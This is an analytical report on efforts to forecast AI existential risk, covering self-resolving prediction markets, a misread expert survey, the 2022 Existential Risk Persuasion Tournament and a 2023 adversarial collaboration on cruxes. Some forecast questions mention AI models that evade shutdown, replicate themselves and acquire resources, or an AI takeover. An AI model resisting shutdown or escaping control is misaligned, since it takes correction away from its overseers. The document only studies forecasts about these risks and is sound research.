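In reciprocal scoring, the two teams work apart. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which each forecaster sees all the earlier forecasts before making one. After every forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from q to q′ earns

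r × ln(q′ / q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q′) / (1 − q))

where r is the last forecast. Someone who raises the market from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 nats if it closes at 25%, or $85 at $1,000 per nat. If it closes at 8%, they lose $53.

Scoring each forecast against the very next one would be easy to exploit. Under a log score, two people who agree on 90% each lose 0.33 nats, while two who agree on 50% each lose 0.69, so a forecaster gains by pushing the next person toward certainty. To prevent this, the design pays the last few participants a flat fee. Everyone else then has several forecasters with fresh information between them and the person whose forecast settles their pay. That information outweighs any attempt to mislead. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning it is each person's best policy if everyone else is honest. If everyone repeats the same number,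 nobody improves on the previous forecast, so the scored payments are zero.

The proof assumes fully rational forecasters who start from a common prior and whose pieces of information are independent, given the truth. Forecasters of AI risk don't share a prior. If a skeptic and a concerned expert can read the same history of forecasts and still end up far apart, the closing forecast depends on which of them comes last. Forecasters would then be betting partly on the mix of skeptics and concerned experts. Srinivasan and colleagues describe empirical tests as the most important next step.

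*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the design promising but raises a concern about the assumption that everyone takes part exactly once. The last forecaster also has great power over everyone else's pay, and the closing is random so that this person doesn't know in time that they are last. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a related play-money market with a chat where experts share what they know. A random draw settles the market, so a final price of 30% gives "yes" a 30% chance of winning. The paper argues that experts would trade as if the truth would settle the market, though it admits that part of its reasoning is not fully formal.

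*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 mechanism by Srinivasan and coauthors that rewards people for their reasons instead of their probabilities. Two forecasters who both say 30% may have read the same article or two different ones, and only their reasons show which.

In Hossain and colleagues' own market, traders can submit evidence as well as forecasts. Once enough evidence has arrived, the market draws the winning answer at random, with better odds for the answer that more of the evidence supports. Their main example is a contest between two AI models, where each piece of evidence is a test question that each model gets right or wrong. Arguments about extinction are much harder to score. The odds also depend on a setting called the temperature, which the organizer chooses. If 60% of the evidence supports one answer and 40% supports the only other answer,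 the first wins 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 55% of the time at a temperature of 1. The market price on a question like AI catastrophe would therefore partly reflect the organizer's choice of temperature.

### What 23% meant

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. This asked for a prediction of other people's beliefs, which can differ from the respondent's own belief. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

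The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025 a reader objected that the scenario only had to be the closest of the three, not come true as described. The reader then noticed a more basic problem, that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may well think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

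Three panelists could all answer 23% and mean very different things:

- One is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so sees no chance of a majority for it.
- Another sees a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone chooses it.
- A third sees a 46% chance that half the panel will choose it, and otherwise expects nobody to.

The critic titotal agreed with the objection, raised it with the institute and published a full explanation of the error. The institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario. The answers did not change, and nobody can recover the experts' own probabilities from them.

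A survey can avoid this by asking respondents both what they believe and what they expect others to say. The 2022 proposal included paired questions for this purpose. But for outcomes in 2100, only the second answer can earn a prompt payment for accuracy, so the incentive is weakest for the first, which would show whether respondents had changed their minds.

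## Four months of paid debate between AI experts and superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the first large test of these ideas on AI risk. It ran from June to October, and FRI published the main results in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. Very little of the money on offer depended on participants' own beliefs about AI in 2100.

### Who took part

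The organizers advertised for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Someone who worked the minimum hours for the minimum fee would have earned $42 to $56 an hour, which is good pay for a graduate student but probably a weak incentive for a senior AI researcher.

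More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. These details come from the published article as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, the AI model Claude's comparison of the article with its 2023 draft.

The dropout figures show that the 169 participants comprised 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to the published article, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s announcement cites dropout rates of 19% and 51%, which fit only those starting numbers. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with FRI, reverses these numbers, which would make the dropout rates 10% and 56%. Her summary gives 80 superforecasters, but its table of forecasts includes 88.

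Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The others worked on subjects such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. If the AI experts dropped out at the same rate as the other experts, about 15 remained at the end to debate 72 superforecasters.

The experts were also an unusual sample of their professions. About 42% of them, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them prioritize extinction risk. Many of these experts had probably formed a view of AI risk long before June 2022. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said that most of the experts already had considered views. People who have already thought about a subject carefully have less to learn from four months of discussion. AI researchers who had never thought about extinction might have given lower estimates and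 changed them more.

### What the money rewarded

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a debate in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the two sides could debate before everyone forecast again. A fourth stage followed, and forecasting closed on October 31. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

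The organizers told applicants on the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would compete on both accuracy and persuasiveness. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organizers replaced payment for accuracy with reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. They awarded separate prizes for good written reasons.

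A superforecaster who put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% and correctly predicted that the experts would say 3% would earn a high score for that prediction. If the experts then persuaded her that 3% was right, she would earn no more. The scheme therefore rewarded her for understanding the other side but not for agreeing with it. The prizes for persuasion likewise rewarded the person making the argument and offered the listener nothing for being open to it.

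Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked whether bad incentives could explain the superforecasters' low estimates, since nobody would be rewarded for predicting the end of the world. He thought not, because most of the money was for things other than predicting extinction, and for the rest the organizers mainly relied on people with good records to give their honest impressions. He also doubted that anyone would bother to distort a forecast of 0.4% or 3% for such a tiny gain in money or credibility. His argument is a reasonable defense of the participants' honesty, but it also implies that the money was too weak an incentive to improve the long-range forecasts much.

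The biggest limitation of the XPT as a test of payment is that it had no unpaid comparison group. Because every participant could earn money, the results can't show whether payment had no effect, drew the sides together slightly while something else drove them apart, or hardened views that would have softened in an ordinary conversation. To find out, the organizers would have needed to give a random half of the participants a flat fee and put them through the same debate. Comparing the most active participants with the least active wouldn't answer the question, because people who choose to work hard on a tournament differ in other ways from people who don't.

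### Where the two sides finished

The threshold for an AI catastrophe was the tournament's usual one, more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years. Extinction included any outcome in which AI reduced the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these final medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
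| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

By 2100, the experts' median is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will cause a disaster on this scale at all. Once a catastrophe has happened, the two sides are fairly close on whether it would go on to finish humanity off. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. (This is rough, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.)

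FRI reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Measuring any change requires following the same people throughout, because dropout alone can shift a median. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered questions about AI extinction in a follow-up survey. The median tournament forecast of those superforecasters had been 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all the superforecasters. For the 21 surveyed experts whose tournament forecasts Hadshar includes, it was 2%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. In both cases the people who stayed for the survey were less worried than the full group, so someone who compared everyone at the start with those who remained at the end could easily mistake this difference for persuasion.

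After reading about the tournament, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, without being paid to do so. That reduced the odds by between a third and a half. He changed his estimate because he felt uneasy about disagreeing with so many well-qualified people, but reading the arguments some of them had used kept him from lowering it further. The participants could also see their opponents' numbers, but most of them didn't defer.

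The two sides agreed more about where to direct resources than about how likely the risks were. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, before and after the tournament. But when FRI later asked them to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which is compatible with putting the risk of extinction at 0.38%.

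### Were the participants looking for confirmation?

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence when they wouldn't get feedback for a long time. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding could also reflect a sincere belief that the danger is decades away. Some of the pattern may also come from selection, because any group chosen for its high long-range forecasts will tend to look less unusual on other questions. How "extreme" the forecasts look also depends on the measure. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction grows from almost nothing in 2030 to 2.6 percentage points in 2100, but the ratio between their forecasts shrinks from 200 to about 8. Forecasts as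 low as 0.0001% are too unreliable to give the 200 much weight, but the ratios are not evidence that the two groups agreed about the near term and disagreed only on forecasts nobody could check.

The organizers could pay for accuracy on short-range questions, but they used reciprocal scoring for anything after 2030. If forecasts become more extreme after that date, the cause could be distant feedback, the end of payment for accuracy, or a more uncertain future. Unpaid short-range questions would have helped to separate these explanations.

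The overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence, though they also have ordinary explanations. Someone who believes the risk is 20%, and knows nothing about the other participants, should guess that their forecasts are near 20% as well. A forecaster who knows only her own estimate does this in the model from the 2022 proposal by Karger and colleagues. Such a guess is harder to justify after months of reading what other people think. But participants saw only a small part of the tournament, and anyone on an unusually worried team would have guessed too high for everybody else.

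If people were seeking confirmation, the skeptical superforecasters should have been doing it too, since their views didn't move either. The two findings concern only the worried side. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' views about equally well, so the superforecasters don't seem to have been especially unaware of what their opponents thought.

An explanation that focuses on AI enthusiasts also does not easily account for the forecasts on nuclear war. A reader of FRI's announcement calculated that the domain experts' median for extinction from nuclear war, 0.55%, was 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. That is almost the same ratio as for AI, although in percentage points the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. FRI also found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear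 weapons. The participants appear to differ in something more general than attachment to one theory about AI.

Participants probably did seek confirmation of their views to some extent, as people do in most arguments. But the XPT's forecasts alone can't show whether someone ignored a good argument or considered it fairly and found it weak. To test this directly, researchers would need to look at what participants read and how they judged it. For example, they could give people equally good arguments for high and low risk and record which ones they criticize.

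### Why good predictors of opinion gave lower estimates

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts. The same top fifth of experts gave a median of 3% for AI catastrophe, against 12% for all AI experts.

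The top fifth of AI experts was five people, so their median forecast is one person's forecast. That is too little evidence to conclude that the most perceptive people were the least worried, or that the worry is overdone.

The measure may also favor low estimates, whether or not they are correct. Suppose everyone assumes that others agree with them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.4% will then predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly and miss the experts' by 2.6 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 10% will miss the experts' median by 7 points and the superforecasters' by more than 9, and so will get a worse score even if 10% is correct.

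Hadshar mentions another possible cause. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Knowing one another's opinions is a skill, but it has no obvious bearing on whether AI will kill everyone.

There is some evidence that people who predict others well also make more accurate short-range forecasts. But on the questions resolved so far, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. If general forecasting skill led people to low estimates of risk, the participants with the best short-range records should have been less worried.

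### What the participants blamed

Peter McCluskey took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of them. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says that he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A respectable publication on some catastrophic risk seemed to be enough to qualify someone as an expert. Another participant, who was skeptical of the danger, complained that most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. Both sides may have been right to think their opponents knew too little to be worth deferring to.

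McCluskey's main complaint is that 59 questions were too many. FRI counts 172, apparently because it counts different dates and parts of a question separately. The organizers assigned each person at least 15 questions to concentrate on and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have ignored most of the questions and argued about the cruxes, such as when AI with human-level abilities would become dangerous and how suddenly it might surpass that level.

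The arithmetic supports him, since three hours a week for 16 weeks is 48 hours. Split equally among 15 questions, that allows a little over three hours each for reading, forecasting, writing and debate. Split among all 59, it allows 49 minutes each. Another participant found a note showing that a single initial forecast about pandemics had taken around 90 minutes. At that pace, initial forecasts on all 59 questions would have taken about 88 hours, not including debate.

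By the time the two sides met, many people were tired. The participant who kept that note had steadily lost motivation. Teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten the question, and many of their notes seemed hastily written. The team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous, and the participant thought a team of three to five would have been more engaging. A member of another group said only about a third of its people joined the discussion. McCluskey thought the debate reached sharply diminishing returns within a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

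Another participant blamed the written format. They had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart, and they kept wanting to set up calls to find the source of a disagreement.

McCluskey did have one success, with a teammate who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the teammate came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the teammate had several similar objections that he never got around to describing. Someone with five independent reasons to dismiss a risk can give up one of them and hardly change their forecast, so a tournament that records only forecasts will miss this kind of persuasion.

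McCluskey says many superforecasters saw the recent progress in AI as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He admits he was unprepared, because he had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people still thought it was overhyped. In 2022 he also had much less evidence to show them than he would have had a year later.

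McCluskey guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. FRI's survey after the tournament allows a rough check. The superforecasters who answered gave a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 0.225%, and the AI experts gave 2%, about 9 times as high. FRI then asked them to assume that by 2070 AI would be "transformative", meaning that world output in some year would be more than 15% above its previous peak. The medians became 1% and 3%, so the experts' was 3 times as high. The assumption therefore removes about half of the gap on a multiplicative scale (3 × 3 = 9), which is consistent with McCluskey's guess.

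The match is partly luck, because the survey had only 23 experts on this question and many of the answers were round numbers. When FRI asked them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly, the medians were 1% and 6%, still a ratio of 6. How much of the dispute is about the power of AI therefore depends on how one defines powerful AI.

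These complaints about effort and attention may not fully explain why the two sides kept disagreeing. The most active participants also barely changed their minds, and a 2023 follow-up in which 22 people discussed only AI for eight weeks brought the two sides little closer. Fewer questions and better conversations would probably have produced more understanding, but it is much less clear that they would have produced agreement.

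Dropout troubled reviewers as well as participants. The Unjournal, an organization that publishes evaluations of research, released two reviews of the working paper in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluation examined whether the researchers had adequately considered bias from dropout, whether they had chosen suitable experts, and whether their confidence intervals captured the real uncertainty. The paper's intervals show how much a group's median might have changed with a different sample of similar people, but they leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty and any error the whole group shares.

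The reviewers also worried about anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The background material for the AI question included earlier estimates, several of which were 5%, and this might have kept the experts' forecasts near that figure. But anchoring doesn't explain why the superforecasters, who saw the same list, ended up so far below 5%, unless they were less susceptible to it.

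In the Delphi method, an older way of combining expert opinion, people forecast anonymously over several rounds and see controlled summaries of one another's reasons. After the first stage of the XPT, participants were not necessarily anonymous, and they could see one another's forecasts earlier than most Delphi studies allow. In the published article, Karger and colleagues concede that this choice "may have been a mistake", since people change their minds more easily when they have no public commitment to defend. Even under a made-up username, a person can become known for a position over four months. One participant suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. If so, giving up a forecast also meant letting down one's own side. Karger and colleagues suggest that a future tournament should encourage or require anonymous judgments at all four stages.

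## Eight weeks of searching for questions that would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023, FRI asked eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants to work together instead of competing. They searched for cruxes, meaning questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030, that would change their estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Researchers call such joint work between opponents an adversarial collaboration. FRI released its report in 2024, and the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

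### Paid for time, not accuracy

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them for up to ten. Rosenberg and colleagues describe pay based on hours worked, not accuracy. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics had extra reading and seminars, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

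Rewarding accuracy would have been even harder than in 2022. Most of the work was conditional forecasting, such as estimating the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if some event happens by 2030, and nobody can score such a forecast if the event does not happen.

The pay secured participants' time and attention, which participants in the 2022 tournament had found scarce. This time they discussed one subject instead of dozens, in calls as well as in writing. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two were asked to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The skeptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff had recommended some of the concerned participants.

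### Small movements, mostly for outside reasons

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. In odds, the concerned group's median went from 333 times the skeptics' median to about 208 times. The groups as a whole showed no sign of hardening and little sign of having persuaded each other.

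Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 that spring. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Of the others, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a non-catastrophic AI takeover, and one gave no explanation. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

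FRI had no comparison group that only followed the news for two months, so it is unclear how much of the five-point fall came from the debate. The reasons participants gave suggest that a good part of it had other causes.

Small changes are normal in adversarial collaborations. Isch and colleagues found that about 34% of their respondents said they had changed their views somewhat, 24% said they hadn't, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favored their opponent. Those scholars had run a study together and seen its results, while FRI's participants spent eight weeks deciding which results to wait for, so they had less reason to change their minds.

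Readers disagreed about what the skeptics' resistance implies. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, one superforecaster said that an argument that fails to move careful people after so many hours is probably weak. Others replied that FRI had picked these superforecasters because they disagreed, and that their good records were on geopolitical questions lasting months. A domain expert from the skeptical group thought the resistance was still informative, because the skeptics could have started low and then risen by a few points after finding holes in their early thinking. That seems right, since FRI's selection explains why the skeptics started so low but does not fully explain why they stayed there.

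### What one answer is worth

Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that people spent about ten minutes on and four that they spent about an hour on. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not happen.

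They ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve their log score on the catastrophe question. It uses a measure of the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Let u be the current probability of catastrophe and c the probability of the crux. Let u₁ be the probability of catastrophe if the crux happens, and u₀ the probability if it does not. Then

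VOI = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

with logarithms to base 10. In the report's example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and gives the crux a 20% chance. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The value of information is

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

For comparison, a question that revealed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.25 × log(1 / 0.25) + 0.75 × log(1 / 0.75) = 0.244. The crux is worth about 5% of that. Its answer could lower her forecast by almost 19 points, but there is an 80% chance that it will instead raise her forecast by less than five points.

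For the median concerned participant, the single most informative question was worth 5.3% as much as knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For the median skeptic, it was worth 9.5%. The skeptics' percentage is higher only because someone who puts the risk at 1% is already nearly sure of the answer and would learn little from certainty. Both figures are probably too high, since picking each person's best question from a few dozen quick guesses will also pick out some of their wildest guesses.

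### Why the best shared crux closes only 5% of the gap

To find questions that would bring two people together, Rosenberg and colleagues used value of discrimination (VOD), the expected fall in their disagreement once they learn the answer. If their probabilities of catastrophe are a and b, their disagreement is

G = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

and

VOD = G now − (c × G if the crux happens + (1 − c) × G if it does not)

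The two people usually disagree about c as well, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative.

The best convergent crux concerned METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, 49 had this as their most convergent question. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, to whom they gave the aliases Blake and Yael:

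| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of a finding is 22.2%. Disagreement, as measured by G, is 0.493 now, and its expected value afterwards is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466, about 5% lower. The report converts this to a 1.2-point reduction in the 22.7-point gap between the two sides, but averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of only 1.0 point.

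The fall is small because Yael, like any consistent forecaster, expects no change on average: 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, her current forecast. By her own numbers, the question should not narrow the gap. The narrowing appears only because Blake considers the finding less likely than she does, which makes the combined chance 9.3 points lower than hers. Her forecast would be 11.1 points higher with the finding than without it, so the fall is 0.093 × 11.1 = 1.0 point.

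We can therefore expect a crux to settle a dispute only if the two people disagree widely about whether the event will happen and agree about what it would mean for the risk. In an invented example from the report, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. Alice gives such a transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning the answer would remove over 99% of their disagreement. One real pair partly fit this pattern. Flint, a skeptic, gave the METR finding a 1% chance, while Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%, and learning the answer should close 23% of their disagreement. But such pairs are rare, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if one question could resolve so much of a disagreement, the two people would probably disagree less already.

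A convergent crux is expected to narrow a disagreement, but it can also widen it. If METR reports the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael will both be more worried and further apart. They are expected to converge because the more likely outcome is that nobody finds those abilities and Yael worries a little less. The skeptics' own forecasts imply that they are unlikely to become much more worried. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, or more than a 0.5% chance of ever raising it to 20%.

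The 5% is for a single question. FRI did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, which might change their beliefs much more.

### Different questions for each side

The two groups mostly expected the answers to different questions to change their minds. The table shows the value of each question to the median member of each group, as a percentage of the value of knowing the outcome for certain.

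| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts the risk at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| Evaluators find the abilities in the METR question | 0.90% | 1.35% |
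| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |

The concerned participants already thought that a powerful AI could kill everyone, so they wanted to know whether anyone could control it and get it to pursue the goals its designers intend, which is called alignment. Many skeptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, so they cared more about lethal technology and real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Neither the median skeptic nor the median concerned participant would change their forecast if US growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or if the government required tests of AI systems before deployment.

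The most divergent crux by 2030 was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley started at 30% and would drop to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic, started at one in a billion and would not move in either case. She also thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds, which brings the combined chance that they will down to about 5%. Riley will therefore most likely become more worried while Claire stays put, and their expected disagreement grows by about 10%. If the gap widens in this way, it will follow from forecasts they gave in 2023, so it will not be a sign of hardening.

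Participants sometimes disagreed even about whether an event would be good or bad news. FRI asked about transformative growth by 2070, using the same 15% threshold as in its survey after the 2022 tournament. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower their estimate, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought the growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

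### Can people predict their own reactions?

All these calculations assume that people know how they would respond to hypothetical events, and there is reason to doubt that they do. One question described two AI-caused disasters within a few years, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that this would put the risk at 37%. After about an hour on a fuller version of the question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

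The concerned participants also tended to say that particular new AI policies would not affect their forecasts much, but three of them then lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers were paying more attention. Another difficulty is that the same person could report a different overall risk from one crux to the next, according to the data file in *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's collection of the study's code and forecasts.

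People may also picture different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried participant might imagine one that holds out against a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine something that only technically meets the definition. They could then appear to disagree about the evidence even though they would respond the same way to any actual event.

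The forecasts are still a useful record. Isch and colleagues suggest that scholars should write down their beliefs, and what various results would imply, before a joint study begins, because this makes it harder to cling to a failed theory. FRI's participants did something similar. If evaluators have found nothing by the end of 2030, Yael should be close to 19.4%. If she is still at 23% and cannot point to any other alarming news, that would be some evidence of entrenchment. The skeptics' median forecast after a METR finding was 1%, so it would also be some evidence of entrenchment if a skeptic who had predicted moving to 1% stayed at 0.1% without a good explanation.

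### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups sounded much more alike when FRI asked about longer periods and a wider range of disasters. The list included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, all as a result of AI. These are the median forecasts:

| When at least one of these happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
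| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the skeptics see a 30% chance of severe harm and the concerned group 40%. (The skeptics' other medians add up to nearly 40%, because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.) No one has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years, so this agreement is poor evidence about the actual risk. It does count against the idea that the skeptics refuse to believe bad news about AI, because people avoiding an unpleasant conclusion would be unlikely to give a 30% chance of severe harm.

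Much of the dispute is about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Skeptics expected that some important tasks would remain ones only humans could do for a long time, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned.

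The definition of existential catastrophe explains less of the disagreement. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

In making these forecasts, the skeptics saw extinction as requiring a long chain of events to all go wrong, while the concerned participants thought that survival would require many things to go right. This difference affects a forecast far more than the exact odds of any one event. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 60% chance. If extinction requires all five, its probability is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If survival requires all five, the probability of extinction is about 92%.

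In a survey at the end, each side could summarize most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main problem. But a reader of FRI's post noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's list. That argument, that survival requires many things to go right, is the mirror image of the skeptics' own main argument.

FRI also reports that the concerned participants trust theoretical arguments with many steps more than the skeptics do. One commenter suggested that their position forces them to, since skeptics can point to history, while anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain why. Another asked whether they trust such arguments on other subjects too. If they do, the two groups differ in general outlook, but if they trust them only about AI, it looks more like special pleading. Researchers could test this by giving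 the same people long arguments about unrelated topics.

### Waiting for trusted people to move

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the alignment researchers' views said that this halving would not affect their own forecast.

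This could be conformity, with people adopting the views of a group they want to belong to. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treat a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that something important has happened. They have a good case. The median superforecaster's view in 2030 will reflect seven years of news, so it should be more informative than any single event, even to someone who doesn't care about approval. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters themselves, so the question was partly about their own future opinions. Gus, a skeptic, sensibly said that his reaction to the alignment researchers would "depend on why they are changing their mind".

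Trust does not explain as well why people would learn so much from their own side and so little from the other. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes an ideal in which people who disagree remember that they could be wrong and adjust their views for what others think. People who give the other side's views no weight fall short of that ideal, even if they started from different priors.

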